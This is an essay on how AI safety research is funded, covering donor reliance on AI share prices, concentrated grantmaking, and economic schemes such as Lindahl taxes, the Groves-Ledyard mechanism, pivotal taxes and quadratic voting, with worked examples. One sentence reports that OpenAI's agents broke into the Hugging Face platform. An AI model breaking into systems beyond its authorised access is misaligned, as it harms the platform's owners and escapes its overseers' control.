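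Recent giving does not look like simple displacement, however. The Alignment Project's total grew when new partners joined, and Coefficient Giving increased its own commitments while expecting a wave of new donors. It reasons that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than money in two years. In that case, the prospect of other people's gifts can lead a donor to give sooner. These examples do not settle how much displacement occurs, because nobody can observe what the partners would have funded otherwise. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI maintains that its grant to the Alignment Project increases the number of projects that can receive support, which is true of the programme but not necessarily of the field.

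### Donations that depend on AI share prices

The new donors whom Coefficient Giving expects are mostly people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many of its 5,300 employees also plan to give, and the company matches their gifts of shares with more shares. (Anthropic has separately planned a Public Benefit Fund, and OpenAI has a foundation, both of which raise questions about equity stakes.)

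Nan Ransohoff, who heads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, similarly projects roughly $40 billion. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes his projection as conditional on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

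These figures cover all kinds of charity, including global health and animal welfare. The American safety budget implied by Jones's method would take about 9 per cent of Ransohoff's $37 billion at an elasticity of 0.001, and nearly all of it at 0.01. Much of the $37 billion is also not yet available, because many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

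In early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledge at about $37.8 billion. By November the pledge's value had roughly tripled, although the founders had not promised a larger share of their wealth. It could fall just as quickly. Each 1 per cent drop in the listing price would remove $1.12 billion from the pledge, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

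Safety organisations have been through such a collapse before. When the cryptocurrency company FTX failed in 2022, charities lost grants promised by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who later went to prison for fraud. They also faced demands to return some of the money they had already received. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts from legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole industry collapsed. Organisations would then keep their past grants, but those that had hired staff in expectation of next year's grants could still lose that funding.

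A link between AI share prices and safety funding has some merit. If fast progress makes AI both more valuable and more dangerous, donors who hold AI shares become richer as the need for safety work grows. But a serious accident can also make shares fall, which would shrink the money for independent research just when the public most wanted it. Strict regulation could have a similar effect. A donor who holds AI shares may sincerely want safer systems and still lose billions from a rule that delays AI releases.

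Moskovitz and Tuna have tried to address this conflict by moving their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025, into a non-profit vehicle so that they would not profit personally, as Forbes India's *Change agents* recounts. A higher share price would still mean more money for their causes. But the stake was small compared with the roughly $21 billion that they and their foundation held, so Coefficient Giving's present budget depends much less on Anthropic's share price than the expected wave of new money does.

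### A few people choose the projects

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. If they soon direct $1 billion a year, each will be responsible for about $17 million to $33 million of it. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. If a few colleagues make the same error of judgement, they could therefore leave a whole line of research unfunded, and researchers they reject may have few other places to apply.

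Expert review reduces this danger but does not eliminate it. UK AISI's staff scored every application to the Alignment Project for relevance, originality, feasibility and other qualities, then sent full proposals to outside experts and a moderation board. OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists a Google DeepMind scientist and the chief executive of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that Coefficient Giving funds, among the members of the programme's advisory board. Overlaps like these are hard to avoid in a small field and are not evidence of improper decisions, but they make it more likely that different funders will favour the same ideas.

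Donors from the AI industry may also hesitate to fund its critics. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group in order to protect Anthropic's interests. Transformer, which reported the accusation, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. A grantmaker might also refuse because it thinks a campaign is ineffective, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason applies when the same few people control most of the money.

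The conflict is more direct if the recipient is supposed to check the donor's company. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has acknowledged that its employees could become major donors to the non-profit groups that might review its safety claims. Paying such reviewers without compromising their independence is a separate problem from funding research, where a donor's preferences may distort which topics get studied even if no one changes a finding.

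### What voluntary money does well

Private funders can decide quickly, which matters if the danger is only a few years away. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician and Fields Medal winner, 12 days after their first conversation. The money will help him set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Resolution's much larger grant took six weeks. By contrast, the Alignment Project made its first awards about seven months after its launch, and in June 2026 American officials were already planning the budget for fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027.

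Private donors can also accept a high chance of failure. *Our grantmaking process* compares one charitable fund's approach to that of a venture capital firm, which backs many start-ups in the hope that a few will succeed. An obscure policy proposal, for example, may achieve nothing or may change what a national government does. This approach suits exploratory safety research. Governments can fund unusual work too, and the Alignment Project's awards range from economics to learning theory. But legislators have to defend failed projects to voters, while a foundation answers mainly to its donors. This weaker accountability lets foundations take more risks, but it also lets a few donors set the agenda.

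Recent events at CAISI strengthen the case for funding that no government controls. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its head four days after he started. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. By November, CAISI still had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

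A foundation can pay researchers to publish findings that an administration would rather keep private, but it cannot require a developer to give them access. Redwood Research helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Grants from Coefficient Giving had paid for Redwood's expertise, but Redwood got access because OpenAI invited it.

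## Charging each beneficiary according to benefit

When donors, developers and governments choose how much to give, people who value safety work can leave whoever values it most to pay for it. In 1919 the economist Erik Lindahl proposed taxing all beneficiaries, each in proportion to their own marginal benefit. In theory this tax, called a benefit-based tax or Lindahl tax, raises exactly the efficient budget. But only the payers know how much they benefit, and they have a reason to hide it because reporting a larger benefit would raise their tax.

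### Finding the shares

Suppose an official runs the scheme for the five groups in the earlier example, each of which values another dollar of research at a/G dollars when the budget is G million dollars. The official announces what share of the cost each group will pay, and each group names the budget it would like at that share. A group that pays 20 cents of every dollar wants more research until another dollar of it is worth only 20 cents to the group. A group with share s therefore asks for a/s million dollars. If the groups ask for different amounts, the official raises the shares of those that asked for the most, lowers the other shares and asks again. The process stops when all five want the same budget.

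| Group | a | Starting share | Budget wanted ($ million) | Adjusted share | Budget wanted ($ million) | Final share | Budget wanted ($ million) | Tax ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 20% | 350 | 30% | 233 | 35% | 200 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 20% | 300 | 28% | 214 | 30% | 200 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 20% | 150 | 16% | 188 | 15% | 200 | 30 |
| D | 20 | 20% | 100 | 13% | 154 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
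| E | 20 | 20% | 100 | 13% | 154 | 10% | 200 | 20 |

At the final shares, each group pays as much of the last dollar spent as that dollar is worth to it. Since the shares cover the whole cost, the groups' marginal benefits from that dollar add up to one dollar, which is the Samuelson condition.

Under this scheme, Group A pays $70 million, the same as it gave voluntarily, but it gets $200 million of research instead of $70 million, which leaves it about $73 million better off. The other groups, which used to pay nothing, gain much less. B pays $60 million for about $63 million of extra benefit, and C, D and E each have a net gain of $1.5 million or less.

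A small change in the numbers turns those gains into losses. If A's a were 80 and B's were 50, the total would still be 200, but A would give $80 million even without the tax. B would then pay $50 million in tax for about $46 million of extra benefit, and C, D and E would lose as well. In this example, the other groups prefer free riding whenever the keenest group accounts for more than about 37 per cent of the total valuation. A field that relies heavily on one donor, as AI safety does on Coefficient Giving, may therefore struggle to persuade the others to accept such a tax, even though it would increase the groups' combined net benefit.

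### What Foley proved

Economists have formalized Lindahl's idea in several ways, and most later work uses the definition in Foley (1970), *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods*. As Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020) recount in *Funding Public Projects*, Foley showed that under standard assumptions there is a set of shares on which everyone agrees. The result is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain unless somebody else lost. It also lies in the core, meaning that no coalition could use its own resources to get a result that all its members prefer.

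No coalition of groups can do better by leaving the scheme. Groups A and B, for example, together pay $130 million in tax. If they left and bought their own research, their best budget would also be $130 million, because beyond that point another million dollars of research is worth less than a million to the two of them combined. They would pay as much as before and get $70 million less research. The same holds for any other coalition of the five groups.

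This guarantee assumes that a coalition that leaves gets only the research it buys, but with a public good, the leavers can go on using what the others fund. If only B left, the budget would fall to $140 million, and B would lose about $21 million of benefit but save $60 million in tax. So the scheme has to be compulsory, even with this guarantee.

### Why payers understate

Even when payment is compulsory, the amount each group pays depends on what it tells the official. Suppose the official asks for each group's a directly, and A reports 35 instead of 70. The reported values add up to 165, so the budget falls to $165 million, and A's tax falls from $70 million to $35 million. The lost research is worth about $13.5 million to A, so the lie leaves A about $21.5 million better off. The other four groups pay the same tax as before and together lose about $25 million of benefit. In the step-by-step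 version, A could tell the same lie by asking for only $100 million when its share is 35 per cent.

| A's report | Budget ($ million) | A's tax ($ million) | A's gain over telling the truth ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (true) | 200 | 70 | 0 |
| 35 | 165 | 35 | 21.5 |
| 0 | 130 | 0 | 39.8 |

If the other groups are honest, A does best by claiming that the research is worth nothing to it, and the others have the same incentive. In this example, a group's tax always equals the number it reports, so choosing what to report is the same as choosing how much to give. If every group reports whatever suits it best given the others' reports, A reports 70 and the rest report zero. The budget is then $70 million, the same as under voluntary giving.

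The match is that exact only because of the logarithms, but the problem is general. Groves and Ledyard (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, show that payers under Lindahl's rule will normally misreport their values and that the public good will be underfunded. A payer who reports a lower value gives up a little of the good and gets a lower price on all of it. The government cannot catch the lie because it has nothing to compare the report with. Economists call this the preference revelation problem.

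Private goods do not have this problem, because someone who pretends not to want bread goes without it. Paul Samuelson doubted that any decentralised scheme could solve the problem for public goods, where, he wrote, "any one person can hope to snatch some selfish benefit".

### A tax that makes honesty pay

Groves and Ledyard designed a tax to prove that such a scheme could exist. Each payer sends the government one number, the amount they want to add to what the others have requested, which can be negative. The budget is the sum of these requests. With five payers, each payer's tax is

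tax = s × G + (γ/2) × [(4/5) × (m − μ)² − σ²],

where s is a fixed share of the cost, G is the budget, m is the payer's own request, μ is the average of the other four requests and σ² is the variance among those four. The number γ (gamma) sets how heavily the government penalises a request that is far from the average.

The penalty makes agreement possible. Without it, five groups with fixed shares of 20 per cent would never settle on a budget. A wants a total of $350 million and D and E want $100 million, so A would raise its request each time the others cut theirs. The σ² term is a refund that makes the taxes add up to the budget. A payer's own request doesn't affect it, so the refund gives nobody a reason to lie.

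With equal shares and a γ of 0.01, the five groups settle as follows.

| Group | Request ($ million) | Price of the last dollar (cents) | Tax ($ million) | Lindahl tax ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 35 | 41.0 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 39.9 | 60 |
| C | 35 | 15 | 39.3 | 30 |
| D | 30 | 10 | 39.9 | 20 |
| E | 30 | 10 | 39.9 | 20 |
| All five | 200 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

The budget is the efficient $200 million. If A asked for a dollar less, it would save 35 cents of tax and lose research worth 35 cents to it, so it has no reason to understate or overstate its request. The mechanism charges everyone the Lindahl price for the last dollar, but not for every earlier dollar. The total bills are almost equal, and D and E pay twice what they would under Lindahl's scheme.

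C is about $8 million worse off than if it had free ridden on A's gift, and D and E are each about $19 million worse off. The government could avoid these losses by setting the fixed shares at 35, 30, 15, 10 and 10 per cent, but it would already have to know the valuations.

Groves and Ledyard (1980), in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods*, point out that their tax can leave a payer worse off than with no public good at all, which Lindahl's never does. It can even bankrupt someone. In their extreme example, everyone but one person wants to spend nearly everything on the public good. That person does not care about it but must pay a share anyway, plus a penalty for having unusual tastes. Leonid Hurwicz and Mark Walker designed other mechanisms that avoid this harm because they lead to Lindahl's result.

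All these schemes assume that each payer chooses the best request while treating the others' requests as fixed. Two large AI developers that agreed on their requests beforehand would violate this assumption. Groves and Ledyard cite a theorem by Hurwicz to explain why they could not use a weaker one. It shows that no scheme can always be efficient, balance its books and give each payer a best answer that doesn't depend on what the others say. Their mechanism gives up the last of these properties, while the pivotal tax, a charge on voters whose stated valuations change the outcome, gives up balanced books.

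### Laboratory tests

Groves and Ledyard did not think it practical to use their mechanism directly, because they had described where the requests would settle but not how payers would reach that point. By then, Vernon Smith had tested a simpler, step-by-step version of the mechanism in experiments with small groups, which quickly reached the efficient result.

Later tests showed that the results depend heavily on γ. Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard Mechanism*, found that subjects settled faster and more steadily when the penalty was high. By their estimate, γ alone explained nearly 70 per cent of the data. Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012) report that in earlier experiments the mechanism came close to its predicted result for some values of γ. They add that a scheme's users would need to know how long it takes to settle and how much efficiency they lose in the meantime. A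 safety fund that sets its budget once a year might get only a few rounds in which to settle.

These experiments used small groups, and *Are Groves–Ledyard Equilibria Attainable?* (1983) gives an example suggesting that a large population might never reach the efficient result even though it exists. The example of the five groups suggests one reason why large numbers could be a problem. Suppose each group consists of a thousand equal people, so that the average tax is $40,000. A member of Group A should request $55,000. If that person doesn't bother to work this out and requests the average of $40,000, the mistake costs them about $1. If every member of every group does the same, the budget still comes out right, but only because the average request was right to begin with, and the government can no longer learn from the requests what people want. The mechanism looks better suited to a dozen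 companies or governments with staff to study the rules than to the general public, although a dozen companies are also the payers most able to collude.

### Measures that could stand in for benefit

A government could charge payers according to something it can observe instead of asking them how much they value the good. They would then have no report to falsify, though they may still be able to change what the government measures.

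Such a measure might be needed both to set the budget and to divide the bill, and errors in the two have different effects. If an estimate of total benefit is half the true figure, the five groups get a budget of $100 million and lose about $39 million a year in net benefits. If the estimate is 50 per cent too high, they get $300 million and lose about $19 million a year. An error in dividing the bill causes no loss by itself as long as the budget stays at $200 million, but it means that some payers want less research than is efficient and others want more.

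A survey of willingness to pay is the only usual candidate that could do both jobs. The government could ask a random sample of people how much they would pay each year for a stated reduction in risk, then charge every member of a group the group's average answer. In a large group, one person's answer hardly affects their own tax, so they gain almost nothing by lying. Groves and Ledyard suggest sampling might be worth exploring for their own rules. But respondents also gain almost nothing by thinking carefully, and few people can say how much they would pay to lower a risk of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. If survey answers differed by a factor of ten, as Chevalier's and Jones's values of a life do, the efficient budget in the example could be $20 million or $200 million.

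Survey answers also depend on who respondents expect to pay for the research. If they think AI companies will pay, they have a reason to exaggerate its value to them, since more research costs them nothing. If the respondents are the companies themselves, there are too few of them to sample. Each would know that its answer sets its own tax, so it would again have a reason to understate its benefit.

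Firms have less reason to lie about insured exposure, meaning the amount of AI-related loss for which they buy cover. With an annual charge of 1 per cent of cover, a firm that declares $100 million less exposure saves $1 million a year but has $100 million less protection. The firm might still do it if it thinks a claim is unlikely, or if it is rich enough to bear its own losses. A bigger problem is that where insurers exclude AI-related harms, the dangers that most need research would add nothing to the measure, and no one insures against human extinction. A charge on cover would also make insurance more expensive, which seems perverse when insurers are among the few outsiders with a financial interest in finding out whether AI systems are safe. Making the insurance compulsory would stop firms from escaping the charge by dropping their cover, but the measure would still leave out catastrophes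 that insurers don't cover.

AI revenue is easier to audit, but it is a poor measure of what anyone gains from safety. In the earlier travel-agency example, the model provider could collect only half of what extra safety training would save the agencies, so a charge on its revenue would reflect at most half of those savings. A developer that gives its model away would pay nothing, even if millions of people depended on it. Two developers with equal revenue would pay the same even if one sold a picture editor and the other ran payments for banks. Companies can also lower their reported AI revenue by selling AI as part of a larger software package and attributing little of the price to the AI.

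AI use seems to track benefit more closely, at least for everyday errors, because people who rely on a system more gain more when it becomes reliable. But a charge based on words processed or computing time could be the same for a birthday poem as for a medical record, where reliability matters more. Heavy users could avoid the charge by running models on their own machines, where nobody meters them, and a charge on every use would discourage harmless uses along with risky ones. Those who are at risk from AI without using it, such as a hospital hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack, would pay nothing even though they also benefit from safety work.

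Suppose use and benefit diverge among the five groups. A is a set of charitable foundations that care a great deal about safety but account for only 10 per cent of AI use. B accounts for 40 per cent, C for 30 per cent, and D and E for 10 per cent each. If a tax in proportion to use funds the efficient budget of $200 million, C pays $60 million, twice its Lindahl tax. At that share, it would prefer a budget of $100 million. A pays only $20 million and would prefer a budget of $700 million. C therefore has good reason to lobby for a smaller budget and A for a larger one, and the budget may depend on which has more influence.

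None of these measures replaces the missing information. The most promising arrangement is probably to set the budget with a sampled survey or an official value of life, and to divide the bill with an audited measure that is hard to manipulate. Payers' shares would then be only loosely related to benefit. Whether that matters depends partly on whether paying by benefit is fair, which is a separate question from whether it is efficient.

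### Dividing a fixed budget among projects

Lindahl's idea can also help decide how to spend money that is already available. In *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, Kroer and Peters (2026) set free riding aside and consider a fixed budget that people with different priorities have to divide among several projects. Each person has an equal or weighted claim on the money and faces personal prices for the projects. A division is a Lindahl equilibrium when everyone would choose it at their own prices. No group can then take its share of the budget and spend it in a way that all its members prefer.

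If every project can use any amount of money, this division is the one that gives the largest product when everyone's benefits are multiplied together. If people contribute different amounts, those who give more count for more. Economists call this the Nash product rule. Brandl and colleagues recommend it for donors who pool their gifts. They prove that the rule spends each donor's money only on projects the donor finds acceptable, and that an extra dollar from a donor raises spending on those projects by at least a dollar.

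The rule gives donors a good reason to contribute, but they can still gain by lying about how much they value each project. Suppose two donors put in $1 million each. Project P is worth 1 per dollar to both, and Project Q is worth 2 per dollar to Donor 1 and nothing to Donor 2. If both are honest, the rule gives all $2 million to P. If Donor 1 claims that P is worthless, the rule splits the money equally between P and Q, and Donor 1's true benefit rises from 2 million to 3 million. Brandl and colleagues cite a proof by Aanund Hylland that every efficient rule is open to such lies unless one person decides the outcome.

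Another difficulty is that safety organisations can often use only so much money at once. Donors call the remaining capacity "room for more funding". *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (Goel, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) gives a small voting example that is easy to apply to donations. In donation terms, three donors put in $1 million each, and each of five projects can use at most $1 million. Donor 1 likes only Projects 1 and 3, Donor 2 likes only Projects 1 and 4, and Donor 3 likes only Projects 2 and 5.

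| Project | Who likes it | Nash product rule ($ million) | A division that no group would leave ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Donors 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Donor 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Donor 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Donor 2 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Donor 3 | 0.33 | 0 |

Under the Nash product rule, each donor sees $1.33 million go to projects they like. But Donors 1 and 2 could use their combined $2 million to fully fund Project 1 and give $500,000 to each of Projects 3 and 4, which would raise that figure to $1.5 million for each of them. The rule in effect penalises them for agreeing. It counts Project 1's funding as a benefit to both, so it directs a third of a million dollars of their money to Donor 3's projects.

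A Lindahl equilibrium avoids this unfairness, but economists did not know how to calculate one efficiently when projects have caps until Kroer and Peters released a method in 2025. Their method tracks how much of each person's money goes to each project, which the Nash product rule does not do, so caps can be added as ordinary constraints. They prove that a computer can approximate the equilibrium as closely as needed in a reasonable time. They also tested the method on data from cities that let residents vote on part of the budget, and it worked even for large cases.

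A pooled safety fund could use the method now if its donors were willing to state their priorities honestly. The method assumes that each dollar given to a project does as much good as the one before until the project reaches its cap. This is only roughly true of research, where the first grant often pays for the best idea. Somebody also has to set the caps, which gives organisations a reason to overstate how much money they can use.

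### When the shared item is a harm

Some collective decisions divide burdens, such as where to put a landfill or which industries should bear the cost of a new environmental target. Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026) show in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* that counting each burden as a negative benefit and applying Lindahl's method does not generally work. Even the idea of a coalition acting on its own fails, because its choice also imposes burdens on people outside it.

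Cookson and colleagues propose two new definitions of a fair division for such cases. Some Lindahl equilibria meet both definitions under a condition that holds when ordinary chores are divided among individuals. When that condition fails, Lindahl equilibria can be notably unfair. This surprised the researchers because Lindahl equilibria for public goods are always fair in this sense. An alternative rule, which first converts the harms into goods, meets one of the two definitions in every case but performs worse than Lindahl's method where that method works.

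A safety budget has a version of this problem if it includes the sixth group described earlier, which regards the research as harmful and has an a of −50. At the efficient budget of $150 million, this group would receive 33 cents for every dollar of research under a Lindahl tax, or $50 million a year. The other five groups would therefore pay $200 million for $150 million of research.

At that price, however, $150 million is the budget the sixth group likes least. Under the formula, each additional million harms the group less than the one before, so it would rather have no research or as much as possible, and no share leads all six groups to ask for the same amount. Foley's proof does not cover this case because Foley assumes that everyone prefers more of the good. A suitable price could exist if each additional million did more harm than the last, but the official would then have to pay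 people for saying that safety research hurts them, without being able to tell who was being truthful.

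## Deciding the budget by vote

Under a Lindahl tax, payers can cut their bills by understating how much they value safety research. A government can remove that incentive by fixing everyone's share of the cost in advance and letting people vote on the size of the budget. But an ordinary vote gives no weight to how strongly people want a larger budget.

### The median voter

Suppose each of the five groups has one vote and pays 20 per cent of the cost. A wants a budget of $350 million, B wants $300 million, C wants $150 million, and D and E each want a budget of $100 million. A budget of $150 million beats any larger one, because C, D and E prefer it, and any smaller one, because A, B and C prefer it. This is an example of the median-voter theorem. The middle voter's favourite budget wins when the options lie on a single scale and each voter likes a budget less the further it is from their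 favourite. Exaggerating doesn't help, since $150 million would still win if A claimed to want $1 billion.

The efficient budget is $200 million, five times the average valuation (a = 40), but with equal shares the winning budget is $150 million, five times the middle group's valuation (a = 30). Howard Bowen's *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources* (1943) shows that majority voting is efficient if everyone pays the same share and marginal benefits are spread symmetrically, so that the middle and the average coincide. If the five values of a were 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20, the groups would vote for $200 million. Voters can also overspend. If three groups had an a of 50 and two had an a of 25, the efficient budget would still be $200 million, but $250 million would win.

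A budget of $150 million forgoes only about $7.5 million a year in net benefits, compared with about $80 million under voluntary giving. But only C gets the budget it wants, so most voters are unhappy with the amount. The textbook chapter *Inefficiency of Majority Rule* (2003) says this is likely with any public good.

However, a majority might reject the tax if A is already giving $70 million voluntarily. At a budget of $150 million, C would pay $30 million for about $23 million of extra benefit, and D and E would each pay $30 million for about $15 million. No other budget with equal shares would leave any of the three better off than free riding on A's gift, so they would vote against the tax if they expected A to keep giving.

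Bowen's symmetry condition is also demanding. Bergstrom (1981), in *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?*, notes that even if everyone has the same tastes and pays an equal share, majority voting is inefficient when incomes are asymmetrically distributed. A few very rich people can raise the average valuation without changing the median.

Bergstrom proposes basing tax rates on income and other observable characteristics, so that a majority votes for an efficient budget. The government would need to know how people's valuations vary with these characteristics, but not each person's own valuation. For example, if the five groups valued research in proportion to their incomes, all five would vote for $200 million under a tax proportional to income. Bergstrom calls this arrangement a pseudo-Lindahl equilibrium, and it works only for some kinds of society.

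How tax bills rise with income therefore affects whether voters choose too much or too little. Robin Barlow claimed that majorities undersupply a public good if the ratio of its income elasticity to its price elasticity exceeds the elasticity of tax rates with respect to income. In the five-group example, halving a group's tax share doubles the budget it wants, so the price elasticity is 1 and Barlow's condition means that valuations rise faster with income than tax shares do. Bergstrom (1973), in *A Note on Efficient Taxation*, found that Barlow's claim is not true in general but holds under some fairly plausible further assumptions.

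### Requiring almost everyone to agree

In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that legislators vote on each spending proposal together with a plan for sharing its cost, and adopt it only if almost everyone consents. His rule protects people from paying for things they value at less than their share of the cost. It also encourages whoever drafts the proposal to look for cost shares that everyone can accept.

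Suppose the budget is $150 million and someone proposes raising it to $200 million. If each of the five groups pays $10 million of the extra cost, the proposal loses by three votes to two, although the total benefit exceeds the cost. If the groups instead pay in proportion to their valuations, all of them gain.

| Group | Benefit of the increase ($ million) | Net gain if each pays 10 ($ million) | Cost in proportion to valuation ($ million) | Net gain ($ million) |
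|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.1 | 10.1 | 17.5 | 2.6 |
| B | 17.3 | 7.3 | 15.0 | 2.3 |
| C | 8.6 | −1.4 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| D | 5.8 | −4.2 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| E | 5.8 | −4.2 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| All five (before rounding) | 57.5 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 7.5 |

If the vote must be unanimous, D can refuse to agree unless it pays nothing. The other groups could cover D's $5 million and still gain more than they pay. But if E makes the same demand, A, B and C would have to pay $50 million for benefits of about $46 million, and the increase would fail. Requiring four votes out of five would stop a single group from blocking the plan, but the other four could then charge that group more than it gains. Wicksell's rule also doesn't solve the preference revelation problem, since D has good reason to claim that it values the increase very little.

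### Charging the voter who changes the result

A vote can reflect how strongly voters care if each states how much money the outcome is worth to them and the side with the larger total wins. Voters would normally exaggerate. To prevent this, Clarke (1971) designed a charge now called the pivotal tax or Clarke tax. *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976) reports that Clarke's papers had made little impact by then, partly because the idea is so counterintuitive and partly because his writing was hard to read.

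A voter pays the charge only if their vote changes the result, and the charge equals the net loss this causes the others. In the vote on the extra $50 million with equal shares, A and B together report a gain of $17.4 million, while C, D and E report a loss of $9.9 million, so the increase passes. Without A, it would have failed, because B's gain of $7.3 million is less than $9.9 million. A pays the difference of about $2.6 million, on top of its $10 million share of the cost. B pays no charge, since the increase would have passed narrowly without B's vote, and the losing groups pay no charge either.

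A does best by reporting its true gain of $10.1 million, because its charge depends only on what the others report. If A reported $5 million, the increase would still pass and A would still pay $2.6 million. If it reported only $2 million, the increase would fail and A would miss out on a net gain of $7.5 million. D would also do worse by exaggerating. If it claimed a loss of $15 million, it would defeat the increase and avoid its true loss of $4.2 million, but it would pay a charge of $11.8 million.

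The same method can set the whole budget. Each group reports its valuation, the government chooses the budget with the largest total net benefit, and each group pays a charge for moving the budget away from what the others would have chosen. If all five groups report honestly, the budget is the efficient $200 million. Each group pays $40 million towards the research, plus a charge that ranges from $0.3 million for C to $3.0 million for A. The charges total about $7 million.

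The method also works for a group that regards the research as harmful, which Lindahl's scheme could not handle. The group's loss counts in the decision, but the group receives no compensation because, as Tideman and Tullock explain, compensating losers would lead them to exaggerate their losses. But a majority could impose heavy losses on a few people. Tideman and Tullock give the example of voters turning someone's house into a park, and suggest constitutional limits on which proposals people can vote on.

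The pivotal tax can also settle votes in which majority rule produces no clear winner. With three options and three voters, a majority may prefer the first option to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. This could easily happen in a vote between spending money on alignment research, shared tests or audits. If voters instead put a money value on each option, the option with the highest total wins. In one of Tideman and Tullock's examples, three options with circular majorities have totals of $90, $80 and $70, so the $90 option wins.

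### Why the government cannot hand the money back

The government must keep the revenue from the pivotal tax away from the voters. If it divided A's $2.6 million charge equally among the five groups, each would receive about $0.5 million. D could then increase its share by claiming to lose $10 million instead of $4.2 million. The increase would still pass, but A's charge would rise to $8.4 million, B would have to pay $5.5 million, and D's fifth of the revenue would grow to about $2.8 million. Adding the revenue to the safety budget would cause a similar problem, because the voters value the research.

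Hurwicz's theorem means that no way of returning all the money to voters can always keep them honest and the result efficient. Tideman and Tullock would waste the money or give it to people who have no vote. They also suggest that two communities could exchange their revenues. Two countries voting on separate safety budgets could do the same, but each would need to be indifferent to what the other spends, which seems unlikely if both benefit from the findings.

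In a large electorate, the charges are small. Tideman and Tullock estimated that the total revenue would roughly equal one voter's ordinary tax bill. For the American federal budget of the time, that was about $2,000, or a thousandth of a penny per person. They considered refunding the revenue equally to be nearly harmless with more than about 100 voters. But a tiny charge also means each voter has almost no influence, and so almost no reason to study the question.

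### Collusion

D and E can defeat the increase without paying anything if they trust each other. If each claims to lose $20 million, they and C report a combined loss of more than $41 million, against the $17.4 million gain reported by A and B. The increase would still fail if only one of them exaggerated, so neither changes the result alone and neither pays a charge. A and B could use the same trick to pass a wasteful proposal.

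A secret ballot makes this harder because D has to rely on E's word. If E promises to exaggerate but reports honestly, the increase still fails, E pays nothing and D pays $11.8 million. Tideman and Tullock calculate that in a large coalition, each member's gain rises with the square of the number of other members. They suspect that their process is still harder to manipulate than most voting methods, especially when people vote on many issues at once. That may be true of a national electorate, but a dozen AI developers who deal with one another every year could easily build the trust they need to collude.

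Tideman (1983), in *An experiment in the demand-revealing process*, tried the pivotal tax in groups of 10 to 60 people. It was somewhat time-consuming but not otherwise difficult to use. Its results differed from those of majority rule in about a tenth of the decisions, and the efficiency gain was a modest 2.25 per cent of the net benefit of deciding efficiently. Many participants liked being able to show how much they cared, but others strongly resisted giving up one person, one vote.

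### Quadratic voting

Lalley and Weyl, in *Quadratic Voting*, write that experience had shown the original form of this idea, published by William Vickrey in 1961, to be usually impractical. They propose a simpler method, whose ancestry Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, trace through Vickrey and Clarke. Under quadratic voting, people buy votes at a price equal to the square of the number they want. One vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. (Quadratic funding, which uses a related formula to match donations, is a separate scheme.)

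Because a voter pays the square of the number of votes bought, one more vote costs roughly twice the number already bought. A voter keeps buying until that cost equals the value of winning multiplied by the chance that one more vote changes the result. If everyone believes this chance is the same, someone who values winning twice as much buys twice as many votes. The side with more to gain in total then wins, which is the efficient result. If every vote cost the same, the voters with the most at stake would keep buying while everyone else bought none.

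Suppose v votes on the extra $50 million cost v² × $10,000, and every group thinks one more vote has a 2 per cent chance of changing the result. Another vote is worth about $200,000 to A, so A stops at about 10.1 votes, which cost it about $1 million. B buys 7.3 votes in favour, and C, D and E together buy 9.9 against. The increase passes, as it does under the pivotal tax.

The assumption about equal chances suits a large electorate better than five groups, since a group the size of A would know that it could swing the result. Collusion is also a problem. One person pays 100 units for ten votes, but ten friends who buy one vote each pay only 10 units in total. The organiser has to check that voters are real people and keep them from trading favours.

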